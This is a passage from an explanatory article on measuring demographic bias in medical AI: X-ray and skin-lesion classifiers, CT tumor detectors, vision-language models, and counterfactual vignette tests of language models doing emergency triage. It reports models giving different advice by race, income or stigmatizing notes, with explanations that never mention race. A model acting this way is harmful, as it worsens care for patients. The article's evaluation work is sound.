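ChestX-ray14, the exception in the table, is a good example of a hospital's influence. It comes from the clinical center of the US National Institutes of Health, which admits only people with an illness that its institutes are studying. Its test set also had very few patients over 80, and its labels cover a different list of diseases, so "no finding" means something slightly different there. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues mention all of this but do not explain the reversal. The Boston data also have a selection problem. The hospital's data on ethnicity and insurance cover only patients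 who had been in intensive care, so those comparisons leave out about 100,000 X-rays.

### Patients, cut-offs and camera angles

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also counted how often the network flagged healthy patients as ill, to check whether it was simply worse at reading some groups' X-rays. If it were, it would both miss more disease and raise more false alarms in those groups. In most cases, though, the groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms. They concluded that the network was selectively labelling underserved patients as healthy.

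Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, offered a different explanation. The network scores each image on how likely it is to be normal, and the original researchers had applied a single cut-off to everyone, even though normal X-rays are more common in some groups than in others. Among women over 40 in CheXpert, 7% of white patients and 9% of Asian and Black patients had no finding. Among women under 40, the figures were 15% for white, 14% for Asian and 21% for Black patients.

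If a network can estimate a patient's age from an X-ray, it will rate an ambiguous image as more likely to be normal when the patient is young. It will then miss more sick young people and give fewer healthy ones a false alarm, which is the pattern in the data. Yang and colleagues could predict from their model's internal features whether a patient was aged 18 to 40, with an AUC of 0.94. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* reports that the models that were better at predicting patients' demographics also tended to have larger gaps in accuracy.

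Bernhardt and colleagues objected that the study could not separate differences in age and disease rates from errors in the recorded diagnoses, which the test set would share with the training set after a random split. They did not claim that the network was fair. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu made a similar complaint in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022). The shared decision threshold is still under discussion, and *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) also traces such differences to it.

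Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had anticipated part of this, arguing that equal miss rates are desirable even if disease rates differ, because a missed disease harms the patient either way. That seems right, but how to fix unequal miss rates still depends on their cause. If the network ranks patients equally well in both groups, a developer can reduce the misses by moving a cut-off, though this will cause more false alarms. If the network can't recognize the disease in one group, moving the cut-off won't help much. Separate cut-offs would also require the software to know each patient's group, and small groups provide too little data to set a cut-off reliably.

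The choice of measure can change which group seems worse off. The network was more likely to miss a disease in young women who had one. But among patients it called healthy, women and younger people were less likely to be ill than men and older people, so a young woman had more reason to trust a "no finding" result.

The way the X-ray was taken is another possible cause. Staff often take the front-to-back view (AP) with a portable machine at the bedside when a patient is too ill to stand. Patients who can stand usually get the back-to-front view (PA). In the images behind *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), 75.9% of white patients' X-rays were AP, compared with 68.9% for Black patients and 66.1% for Hispanic patients. A network that has learned to associate AP views with illness could be more likely to label patients healthy in groups with fewer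 AP views. *RadDiff* (2026) describes a mechanism of this kind, in which differences in how staff take the images make some groups look less abnormal. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used all views together, so their results can't confirm or rule out this explanation.

Treatment can also affect a classifier's accuracy. Earlier researchers had found that programs for detecting a collapsed lung do worse on images without a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The programs may be partly detecting the tube, which doesn't help patients who haven't been treated yet. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) therefore compares six models on images with and without drains, as well as by patient group.

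### Skin lesions, matched patient by patient

Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, dealt with several of these problems by matching. Their Diverse Dermatology Images set has 656 photographs of skin lesions taken at Stanford's clinics from 2010 to 2020, all with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. Dermatologists graded each patient's skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, from I (lightest) to VI (darkest).

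For each lesion on dark skin (types V and VI), the researchers looked for one on light skin (types I and II) with the same diagnosis. The two patients had to be of the same sex and within ten years of each other in age, and the photos had to come from the same three-year period so that the phone cameras were comparable. When no exact match existed, the researchers accepted a similar diagnosis. This gave 207 images of dark skin (48 malignant) and 208 of light skin (49 malignant). They did not match the other 241 images, which showed types III and IV.

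They tested three models that classify lesions as benign or malignant. ModelDerm was available online, and they collected its answers in December 2020. They trained the other two, DeepDerm and HAM 10000, on existing image collections. The last two columns come from an earlier version of the study, *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues, 2021), and leave out uncommon diseases.

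| Classifier | AUC in earlier tests | AUC, whole new set | Light skin | Dark skin | Light skin, common diseases | Dark skin, common diseases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

On dark skin, DeepDerm was no better than guessing. It detected about 34 of 49 cancers on light skin (a sensitivity of 69%) and about 11 of 48 on dark skin (23%). ModelDerm's sensitivity was 41% on light skin and 12% on dark. HAM 10000 missed nearly all the cancers on any skin tone, because the cut-off that suited its original images was wrong for these.

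Skin tone accounts for only part of the fall from the earlier scores. DeepDerm's score fell from 0.88 to 0.61 on light skin, which must have other causes, and was another 0.11 lower on dark skin. Doctors biopsy lesions that worry them, so the test set contains many ambiguous cases. It also includes uncommon diseases that were rare or absent in the classifiers' training data. The light-skinned patients were chosen to match the diagnoses of the dark-skinned ones, so their score is not an estimate for light-skinned patients in general.

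The gap between the two skin tones is better evidence, because matching largely removes diagnosis, age and sex as explanations. Three dermatologists rated the quality of the photographs and found no significant difference between the groups. DeepDerm had been trained on images from the same sites, so an unfamiliar hospital is a less likely cause. Disease type mattered for ModelDerm, whose gap in AUC disappeared when the researchers kept only common diseases, but the gap persisted for the other two models.

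The most likely remaining explanation was the training data. DeepDerm and HAM 10000 had been trained mostly on images of white patients, and ModelDerm on images of white and Asian patients. When the researchers trained DeepDerm and HAM 10000 further on the new set, the gap closed. DeepDerm reached 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark, and HAM 10000 reached 0.74 and 0.77. Without the new images, three training methods designed to make a model reliable across groups had failed to close DeepDerm's gap. However, the extra training used photographs from the same collection as the test, so it also taught the classifiers what a Stanford clinic's photographs look like. Testing them on photographs from another hospital would be a stricter check.

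Judging from the same photographs alone, three dermatologists together caught 72% of cancers on light skin and 59% on dark skin. Daneshjou and colleagues suggest that cameras capture signs such as redness less well on dark skin, and that dermatologists' teaching materials show too little dark skin. Two photographs with similar quality ratings may therefore not be equally informative.

Later research has also found gaps, though smaller than the worst of these. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis from December 2025, found a pooled AUC difference of 0.07 in favor of lighter skin. Performance was best in specialist clinics and worst with smartphone photographs, so measured accuracy would be lower for a group that mostly sends phone pictures even if skin tone made no difference. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin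 Tone Biases* (2025), a dermatologist judged the answers of SkinGPT-4, a chatbot that comments on skin photographs, and diagnostic accuracy differed by 0.10 between the lightest and darkest skin.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take pictures and text, and can answer a question about an X-ray without special training for each disease. Yang and colleagues mainly tested CheXzero, which learned from X-rays and the radiologists' reports on them. They thought a model trained without disease labels might pick up less human bias.

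On 666 CheXpert images, CheXzero was about as accurate as three radiologists or better, with an AUC of 0.917 for an enlarged central chest area, 0.938 for fluid around the lungs and 0.919 for lung opacity. But its miss rate varied much more between groups than theirs did, especially between white men and Black women. The radiologists read the same images, so if the X-rays of Black women had been harder to read, the radiologists should have struggled with them too. However, if the 666 images have the same racial mix as CheXpert as a whole, only about 36 show Black patients.

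The researchers also tested 48 kinds of finding in the Spanish collection. Miss rates differed by more than 5 percentage points between men and women for 31 of the findings, and by more than 20 points between the youngest adults and people over 80 for 45 of them. The researchers didn't match patients by disease severity or image quality, and they say the effect of image quality remains unclear. A second vision-language model, KAD, gave similar results.

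Which type of model was fairer depended on the hospital. On the Boston test images, CheXzero, the newer type, had smaller gaps between patient groups than a conventional DenseNet classifier of similar overall accuracy. On the four outside collections, the DenseNet generally had smaller gaps, so a developer who tested only in Boston would have chosen the less fair model for most of those collections.

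Some tests find no clear gap. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) evaluates UniRG-CXR, a model that writes chest X-ray reports, by scoring how closely each report matched the radiologist's. Higher scores are better, and the average was about 1. Reports scored 1.01 for women and 1.02 for men, and 0.99 for patients under 60 and 1.03 for older patients. None of the 12 comparisons listed was statistically significant, and the paper describes the model as performing equitably. The overall results for sex and age support that description. Among women, though, reports averaged 1.13 for white patients and 0.92 for non-white patients, a difference of about a fifth that may have missed significance only because the groups were small.

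A model can also show no gap between groups because it isn't using the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly available systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. One part of the set was built from 50 cases with each finding and 50 without. Every answer LLaVA-Med-7B gave was yes, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity zero for men and women of any age, which is perfectly fair by the usual measures. MedGemma-27B-text received no images and still scored 91.8% on the 452 questions for which the right answer was always yes.

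To find out which systems used the image, the researchers kept the question and swapped in another patient's X-ray with the opposite label. Four systems, including Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-VL-32B, changed about half of their correct answers, so they relied on the image some of the time. Two radiologists who read a balanced set of 200 cases scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. Because the swap needs only a label for each image, an evaluator could run it for each patient group to check whether a system with equal scores across groups also reads their images equally well.

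The examples in a prompt can also change group scores. Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025), in *BiasICL*, gave vision-language models a few solved cases before asking about skin lesions or collapsed lungs. The models learned each group's disease rate from those examples, and their performance differed between groups even after the researchers controlled for those rates. A group score therefore applies to a model and its prompt together, so a hospital that rewrites the prompt needs to test again.

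Gaps between patient groups can arise in more places in newer systems. *DUCX* (2026) examines agents that read chest X-rays by calling software tools, and distinguishes gaps that come from the tools, the agent's moves between tools, and the language model's reasoning.

### Tumor detectors in six collections

BenchX, the set of abdominal CT scans introduced earlier, combines outside hospitals with group-by-group scores. The 12 models had been trained on a separate public dataset, and Chen and colleagues ran them without further training on six collections that share no patients. They compare groups mostly by F1, which combines missed tumors and false alarms:

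F1 = 2 × tumors caught ÷ (2 × tumors caught + tumors missed + false alarms)

By this measure the hospital matters a great deal. The best models reached about 70% to 74% in three of the collections and only 30% to 35% in the other three. Age seems to matter too, while sex differences were mostly under 10 points. These are the results for nnU-Net, one of the stronger models, in a collection from the eastern United States:

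| | Age 20–40 | Age 40–60 | Age 60–80 | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 54.6% | 68.7% | 84.2% | 76.5% | 80.8% |
| Sensitivity | 52.1% | 65.5% | 75.6% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Specificity | 90.5% | 80.8% | 76.8% | 82.7% | 82.8% |
| AUC | 0.713 | 0.732 | 0.762 | 0.767 | 0.784 |

The 30-point rise in F1 with age is misleading, because F1 depends on how common tumors are among the scans. The published rates imply that about 20% of scans in the youngest of these bands had a tumor, and about 86% in the oldest. A detector that detects 75% of tumors and correctly labels 80% of healthy scans as tumor-free at every age would have an F1 of 59% in the youngest band and 84% in the oldest, though it works equally well in both. The same problem affects the comparison between hospitals.

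Sensitivity and specificity don't have this flaw, and by those measures nnU-Net did miss more tumors in younger adults. But it also raised fewer false alarms for them, much like the chest X-ray network, and the AUC differs by only 0.05. Much of the age gap could therefore come from where the cut-off falls. Chen and colleagues suggest that younger patients' smaller organs make tumors harder to see, but they didn't test this separately.

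The scanning protocol had a clearer effect. Radiologists often inject a contrast dye and take the scan while the dye is in the arteries or, later, the veins. In a collection from northern California, nnU-Net caught 53.6% of tumors on vein-phase scans, 40.0% on artery-phase scans and 30.6% on scans without contrast. Its specificity stayed between 84.8% and 86.6%, so the drop came from a loss of ability rather than a shift in the cut-off. MedNeXt, the strongest model there, caught 71.4% on vein-phase scans and 13.9% on scans without contrast.

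The evidence on ethnicity is much weaker. Nearly two-thirds of the scans have no recorded race. Chen and colleagues report severe drops for Black and Pacific Islander patients at Stanford, but the sensitivities are all 0%, 50% or 100%, which suggests the comparison included about two Black patients and one Pacific Islander patient with tumors.

Even with more patients, an effect of the scanning protocol could be mistaken for an effect of ethnicity or age. Doctors often avoid contrast dye in people with weak kidneys, so a group with more kidney disease would have more scans without contrast and more missed tumors, even if the detector were equally accurate for every group on the same type of scan. Evaluators can check for this by comparing groups within a single contrast phase.

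## Changing one patient attribute at a time in written cases

Groups of hospital patients differ in many ways at once, so a gap in accuracy between them can have several causes. A written case lets an evaluator rule most of these out. The evaluator takes a vignette, changes only the patient's ethnicity, sex, age, income, housing or insurance, and compares the system's answers to the two versions, which are called a counterfactual pair. Economists have tested employers in the same way, by sending out matching job applications under different names.

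*The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4*, an early example from 2023, scored GPT-4's diagnoses and triage advice on 45 vignettes, then repeated the test with "White" or "Black" added to each. Later studies use much the same procedure with many more cases and attributes.

### Working through one pair

In an invented case, a 54-year-old man has had pressure in his chest for 40 minutes. It spreads to his left arm, and he is sweating. One version adds that he has private insurance, another that he has none, and the control doesn't mention insurance. The reference answer is to call an ambulance.

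The evaluator gives the system each version in a fresh conversation. Suppose the advice for the insured man is to call an ambulance, and the advice for the uninsured man is to visit a walk-in clinic in the morning. The second answer is under-triage, which means advising less urgent care than the patient needs. Now suppose the advice for both men is to call an ambulance, and the answer for the uninsured man adds that US emergency departments must examine him even if he can't pay. Both answers are right even though they differ, so the scorer should compare the urgency of the advice, not its wording.

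If the system gives the two men different advice, comparing each answer with the control shows whether the uninsured man got worse advice than usual or the insured man got better advice than usual.

One pair proves little, because a language model can answer the same question differently on two tries. Suppose the evaluator has 100 such pairs, with these results:

| | Uninsured version right | Uninsured version wrong |
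|---|---|---|
| Insured version right | 80 | 9 |
| Insured version wrong | 2 | 9 |

Accuracy is 89% for the insured versions and 82% for the uninsured ones. The gap is 7 points because, out of 100 pairs, the system was right only on the insured version in 9 and only on the uninsured version in 2. It therefore changed between a right and a wrong answer in 11 pairs. If there had been 6 mismatches of each kind, the two groups would have had equal accuracy, even though 12 patients in 100 got a right answer in one version and a wrong one in the other. Evaluators should report the number of these changes as well as the gap.

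Some answers will change by chance rather than because the patient attribute changed. Running the same version of each case twice shows how many changes to expect when the text stays the same. The direction of the changes also helps, since chance should turn right answers wrong about as often as it turns wrong answers right. If 11 answers changed, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 2 would occur by chance about 7% of the time. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, makes this comparison formally.

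### Should the attribute change the answer?

Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AMQA*, a set of paired medical exam questions, use a definition called counterfactual fairness. A system meets it if, for every case and every possible answer,

P(answer | case, attribute a) = P(answer | case, attribute b)

One standard is that changing the attribute should not change the probability of any answer. This suits a chest pain case in which only the patient's insurance changes. For other attributes and illnesses, it would penalize a model for good medicine, so the evaluator has to decide what effect the attribute should have before running the test.

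Sometimes changing one attribute changes the correct care. Aspirin is an ordinary suggestion for a feverish adult, but a six-year-old with flu shouldn't take it, because it can cause a rare and dangerous illness called Reye's syndrome. A chatbot that gives both patients the same advice has failed. Medicine can also be wrong about which attributes should affect care. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) describes how a standard equation for kidney function multiplied the result by 1.212 for Black patients, which made their kidneys seem healthier and delayed their referral to specialists. Researchers refitted the equations without race in 2021. If a test case's reference answer dates from before then, a system would lose marks for leaving race out.

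Other attributes change how likely a disease is. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, is more common in Black Americans than in white Americans, so a doctor might reasonably rank it higher for a Black patient with a long-standing cough. HospiMedica's *Study Reveals Persistent Race and Gender Bias in Medical AI Models* reports that when researchers asked models to write vignettes of patients with various diseases, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025, described too many of the patients with sarcoidosis, lupus and high blood pressure as Black. A model with that bias could overestimate the likelihood of sarcoidosis in Black patients and overlook it in everyone else. For such cases, the evaluator needs actual disease rates to judge how far the ranking should shift, and can accept a change in the order of diagnoses as long as the system still recommends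 the tests that would distinguish between them.

The attribute may also be linked to how the disease appears. Basu (2026) argues in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* that systems can be good at spotting heart attack risk and still fail the woman who says she is "just off". Replacing "man" with "woman" in a vignette about crushing chest pain won't reveal this failure, because the symptoms are still the textbook ones. The evaluator needs a separate case with vaguer symptoms and a confirmed diagnosis. A separate case is also needed for a rash that looks bright red on light skin and purple or brown on dark skin, because changing only the patient's ethnicity can leave the wrong color in the description.

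In the remaining cases, the attribute should not change the advice. For example, a suspected broken wrist needs an X-ray whether the patient is rich or poor. A consistent difference in the advice is a fault in such cases. Most published pairs are meant to be of this kind.

An attribute can be irrelevant to one question about a patient and relevant to another. For example, sex doesn't change how urgently someone with severe abdominal pain needs to see a doctor, but it does change the list of possible causes. Test designers therefore have to judge relevance separately for each question, rather than once for the whole vignette.

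### How authors filter their cases, and where filtering fails

Xiao and colleagues started with 1,273 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing exam. They used fixed rules and GPT-4o to remove questions that had no patient, needed a picture, or had a diagnosis that sex, race or a similar attribute might affect, which left 801. They then took out each patient's sex, race and income, so that "a 67-year-old man" became "a 67-year-old patient". The five models they tested scored about the same before and after this step, which suggests that it did not damage the questions.

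*DiversityMedQA*, a 2024 benchmark, also consists of MedQA questions with the patient's gender or ethnicity altered. Its developers checked that each alteration left the clinical outcome unchanged, and found notable differences in performance between the versions. These differences are harder to interpret if the checks were unreliable, because a model that correctly changes its answer can appear biased if the developers missed even one alteration that affects the outcome.

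Choosing cases by symptom is riskier. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a 2025 evaluation of Chinese language models, uses 19 cases of complaints such as chest pain, headache and abdominal pain, on the grounds that these have little or no link to a patient's social characteristics. The researchers used two values each for sex, ethnicity (Han or minority), education, income and insurance, which makes 32 versions of every case. They ran each version 25 times and collected 45,600 responses, which implies three models.

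The repeats show how much a model's answers vary by chance. Because the design includes every combination of attributes, an analyst can also separate the effect of a low income from that of having no insurance. The models also had to list diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. For abdominal pain, that list should include a pregnancy outside the womb if the patient is a woman of childbearing age, but not if the patient is a man. A difference between the sexes on that case may therefore be correct, while a difference by income is much harder to defend.

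Filtering can also come too early, when an evaluator approves a vignette and then adds a patient description that brings in new medical facts. For *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026), researchers asked ChatGPT to write short patient descriptions without any information relevant to triage. Some contained it anyway, and the researchers had to find and remove it by hand.

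### Emergency advice for 32 kinds of patient

The largest of these studies appeared in Nature Medicine in April 2025. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* describes a test of nine language models on 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, which produced more than 1.7 million recommendations. Half of the cases were real and half synthetic, according to AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI*.

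Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, an earlier and smaller version of the study, explain the method in detail. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 vignettes, and the researchers therefore left that model out of the test. Two physicians reviewed 200 of the vignettes, and fewer than 5% needed changes. Each vignette had a control version and 23 versions that described the patient as, for example, Black, unhoused, bisexual or high-income. The models then answered four multiple-choice questions about each:

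- Is the case urgent?
- How much further testing does the patient need?
- Should the patient go home, stay for observation, or enter a ward or intensive care?
- Does the patient need a mental health assessment?

The nine models included GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2-72B. The researchers queried the commercial models on September 23 and 24, 2024, and newer models have since replaced all nine.

In the published study, the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often when a patient was Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. They recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and were more likely to recommend no further testing for low-income patients.

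These results differ greatly in size. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports a six- to seven-fold increase in mental health recommendations for LGBTQIA+ patients. In the earlier version, describing a patient as Black, Native American, unhoused or transgender raised the share of cases triaged as urgent by only 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points across all the models, and only two of the nine models showed a significant difference individually. With hundreds of thousands of answers, even a tiny shift can be statistically significant, so the size of the shift is a better guide to whether it matters.

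The income result is the clearest error, because a patient's wealth is no medical reason for a CT scan. Mental illness is more common among unhoused people, so a doctor might reasonably ask unhoused patients about it. That reason is weaker when the patient has come in with a sprained ankle, and it can't justify an increase as large as the one reported for LGBTQIA+ patients. The published study concluded that clinical reasoning and guidelines did not support the differences. The earlier version compared each description only with the control, without a reference answer, so it measured changes in advice, not accuracy.

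UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that changing the prompt reduced the bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o.

### FairMedQA's large gaps

AMQA, a benchmark later renamed FairMedQA, is based on 801 filtered questions. Each question has six new versions, in which the patient is Black, white, female, male, low-income or high-income, for a total of 4,806 versions. Xiao and colleagues call these "pairs", but matching the versions two by two gives 2,403 comparisons.

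The gaps are much larger than in most tests of this kind. These are the figures in percentage points for the best and worst of the five models in the first round of tests, which used model versions from September 2024 to April 2025:

| Model | White minus Black | High minus low income | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.9 | 13.2 | 10.9 |
| Qwen-Max | 29.1 | 24.7 | 28.1 |

The researchers tested 12 models on the revised benchmark and found gaps of 3 to 19 points. The October data release, *Replication Package for Creating the FairMedQA Benchmark* (2026), still contains the 801 questions with six versions each.

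However, the two cases in a pair differ in more than the attribute. In one published example, a 67-year-old man with bladder cancer has ringing in his ears a week after chemotherapy. The question is how his drug works against cancer. The ringing suggests cisplatin, which can damage hearing and which kills cancer cells by linking strands of their DNA.

In one version of the case, the patient is a white heterosexual man in an affluent suburb. He is being treated at a nationally recognized cancer center, where staff tested his hearing before treatment. In the other version, he is a Black bisexual man in a poor urban area. He has seen a changing team of doctors at a community clinic, is confused about his treatment, and couldn't get certain standard drugs because of his insurance. GPT-4o chose the right answer for the white man and a wrong one for the Black man.

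At least two of these details are medical. A hearing test before treatment points to a drug that harms hearing, and being refused standard drugs is a reason to doubt that he got cisplatin. GPT-4o named cisplatin for both men and went wrong at the next step, so these two details may not have caused the error. But nobody can tell from this pair whether the word "Black" caused it, because too many other details changed as well.

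Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write the backgrounds and showed it the correct answer to each question. They told it to write "favorable" backgrounds that made the right answer more likely. "Unfavorable" backgrounds had to make a wrong answer more likely and, where possible, hint at another diagnosis, without changing the medical evidence. GPT-4o-mini then answered each question with the background added. If the background didn't have the intended effect, GPT-4.1 rewrote it up to twice. Four reviewers, two of them with medical training, checked all 4,806 versions at the end and edited fewer than 100.

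Changing the label alone has much less effect. Xiao and colleagues compare their results with those on Counterfactual Patient Variations, an earlier benchmark whose pairs differ in a single attribute. The gaps below are again in percentage points:

| Model | Pairs | White and Black | Male and female |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Label only | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Label and background | 20.1 | 16.9 |
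| GPT-4o | Label only | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o | Label and background | 18.7 | 14.1 |

Xiao and colleagues treat the bigger gaps as a sign of a better benchmark. The comparison is rough because the two sets use different questions, but it suggests that most of the gap comes from the background text. FairMedQA is good evidence that misleading social details can cause a model to make errors, which matters because real notes about poor patients contain such details. It is weak evidence that models reason worse about patients because they are Black or female. To separate the two effects, the researchers could give the helpful background to the Black patient and the misleading one to the white patient, and see whether the errors depend on the label or the background.

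### Small shifts in one direction

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) matched their cases much more closely in *Disparity Laundering*. They wrote up 120 real emergency cases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston as vignettes, with five versions of each. Four each named a different race for the patient (White, Black, Hispanic or Asian), and the fifth gave no race. The versions were otherwise identical, including their punctuation.

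The researchers tested teams of five copies of a model, because developers now combine copies in the hope that discussion will correct individual mistakes. Each copy first answered alone, then received some of the others' answers and revised its own over two rounds, and a final step produced one decision. The four team layouts differed in whose answers each copy received: everyone's, two neighbors', only the previous copy's, or those passing through a central hub. The answer included a level on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

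The five models were Qwen3-32B, Mistral Small 3.1, MedGemma 27B, Phi-4 and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024 or 2025. Before any discussion, changing White to Black altered the triage level in 6% to 11% of comparisons. The last column gives the average gap between the two versions after discussion, in triage levels:

| Model | Level changed | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent | Gap in team decisions |
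|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 | 25 | 0.031–0.064 |
| Mistral | 10.6% | 127 | 26 | 0.019–0.069 |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 | 24 | 0.039–0.058 |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 | 0.025–0.042 |
| Llama | 7.6% | 99 | 11 | 0.039–0.061 |

A gap of 0.05 is equivalent to moving one Black patient in 20 up by one level. This gap is small, but chance alone should have produced changes in both directions. In all 20 combinations of model and layout, the teams rated the Black version as more urgent on average. The researchers ran each combination three times, and the gap had the same direction in 57 of the 60 runs and was exactly zero in the other three. All the runs used the same 120 cases, so they provide less evidence than 60 separate experiments would.

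Only comparing the two versions of the same patient exposed this shift, and the usual checks would have missed it. On the 60 cases with a reference triage level, the models were off by 0.7 to 1.0 levels on average when answering alone, and the accuracy of each model's teams differed by at most 0.034 levels between Black and white versions. A reviewer reading the written explanations would not have noticed the shift either. In a further run with two of the models, the final triage level differed in 62 of 720 pairs, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race.

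Wang and colleagues also argue that every model has a layout that amplifies the gap, though not always the same one. Their figures support this claim less well. Averaged over the 20 combinations, the gap was 0.044 levels both before and after discussion. The layout can't affect answers that the copies give before they communicate, yet Mistral's gap at that stage ranges from 0.022 to 0.086 across the four layouts. Chance alone therefore produces differences as large as most of those the researchers attribute to layout. It is safer to conclude only that discussion did not remove the gap.

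Most attempts to reduce the gap also failed. Telling the final step to be fair, or hiding the patient's race from it, changed the gap by no more than about 0.02 levels, because the earlier answers had already shifted. Asking each copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of 20 combinations. Leaving race out from the start removes the gap by definition and hardly changed accuracy, but it works only if nothing else in the record reveals the patient's race. Wang and colleagues prefer to give each of the five copies a different version of the patient. When every copy could read all the others' answers, this cut the gap between copies shown a Black patient and copies shown a white patient by 67% to 94%.

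It is harder to say which patient the teams triaged wrongly. The models tended to rate cases as less urgent than the reference level, so in four of the five models the Black versions were slightly closer to it. The result could equally be described as under-triage of white patients or over-triage of Black patients. Wang and colleagues consider it harmful either way, since urgent places are limited and a label shouldn't decide who gets them. That principle is right, but a hospital would need to know which version was wrong before it could correct the system.

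### Checking the change against what happened to the patient

A study from UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas, published in npj Digital Medicine in October 2026, avoids this problem by using real outcomes. The researchers took emergency records from Stanford and Beth Israel Deaconess and paired patients who had seemed equally ill on arrival. In each pair, only one patient later got worse. They asked three open-source models which patient to see first. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) reports that each model, well over half the time, chose the patient who later got worse.

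*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes a study in which researchers added one detail to a patient's record and asked the model to choose between patients again. They counted a switch as harmful if the model moved away from the patient who really did get worse, so the right answer was not in dispute. Across 221,556 comparisons and 18 kinds of detail, the most harmful was a note that the patient visited the emergency department often. It caused harmful switches in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies caused them in up to 9.5%. Both percentages are the highest found for that detail, and the models varied a lot.

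Stigmatizing wording did more harm than neutral wording every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But the paired phrases don't always mean the same thing. One pair contrasts "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". The second patient is at greater immediate risk of an overdose or a serious infection, so a good doctor would treat the two differently. If anything, this makes the result more worrying, because the higher risk is a reason to see that patient sooner.

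Adding race, language or insurance caused no consistent harmful shift. This finding and that of *Disparity Laundering* can both be true. If the word "Black" makes a model rate a patient as slightly more urgent, adding it to the record of someone who is about to get worse will not lower that person's priority, so the UT Southwestern method will count no harm. The study suggests that a hospital testing a triage system should worry at least as much about "frequent visitor" as about race, because a test that varies only demographic labels would miss the largest effects in these records.

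### Patients without labels, and illnesses without cases

Few people state their race when they message a chatbot. A hospital record may list it in a separate field, but a patient's own words usually reveal it indirectly, through a name, a neighborhood, a job or a turn of phrase. A model might ignore the word "Black" in a vignette and still respond to these clues. It might also react more strongly to the label than it would to a real patient, because a label is conspicuous in a short text. The study of proxy variables mentioned earlier tests indirect descriptions for this reason, and researchers have also altered the way patients write.

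Indirect clues are more realistic, but one clue can convey several facts at once. A poor neighborhood, for example, may indicate the patient's income, the local pollution and the distance to a hospital. An evaluator can test the model with both direct and indirect pairs based on the same cases. If the advice changes only in the indirect pairs, the next step is to check whether the clue contains medical information.

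Varying several attributes together raises a similar difficulty, because each added attribute multiplies the versions of a case, but 32 versions of one chest-pain case still represent only one illness. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) examines sex and race in combination for emergency triage, since a model could treat Black women differently even if it shows no overall effect of race or sex. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) also crosses several conditions within each scenario.

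Studies that find no difference need to be interpreted with particular care. *Trustworthiness of LLMs in Grading and Demographic Fairness in Medical RAG*, a 2025 study, found no significant difference in accuracy across 300 pairs that differed in gender and 300 that differed in ethnicity. This is evidence about those questions, but exam questions are now easy for the leading models. Vals AI, which ranks language models, has retired its MedQA test because almost all recent models score above 95%. If a model scores above 95% on both versions of the questions, its two scores must be within 5 points of each other, even if harder cases might produce a larger gap.

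Xiao and colleagues removed every question in which sex or race might affect the diagnosis. This made their pairs easier to interpret, but it also excluded the illnesses in which a mistake about sex or race is most likely to matter. Equal scores on the remaining 801 questions would not show whether a system correctly handles a pregnancy outside the womb or sickle cell disease. An evaluator can keep the discarded questions as a second set, with a separate reference answer for each version, and check that the system changes its advice when it should.

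## Testing in other languages and countries

A test case and its translation form a kind of counterfactual pair. The patient and the illness stay the same and only the language differs, so any drop in accuracy should measure the effect of the language. But a translation can change the medical meaning of a case, and a patient in another country may need different care. The clinic network imagined earlier, which had no Spanish test cases, should consider both problems before ordering 100 translations.

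### Three ways to get the cases

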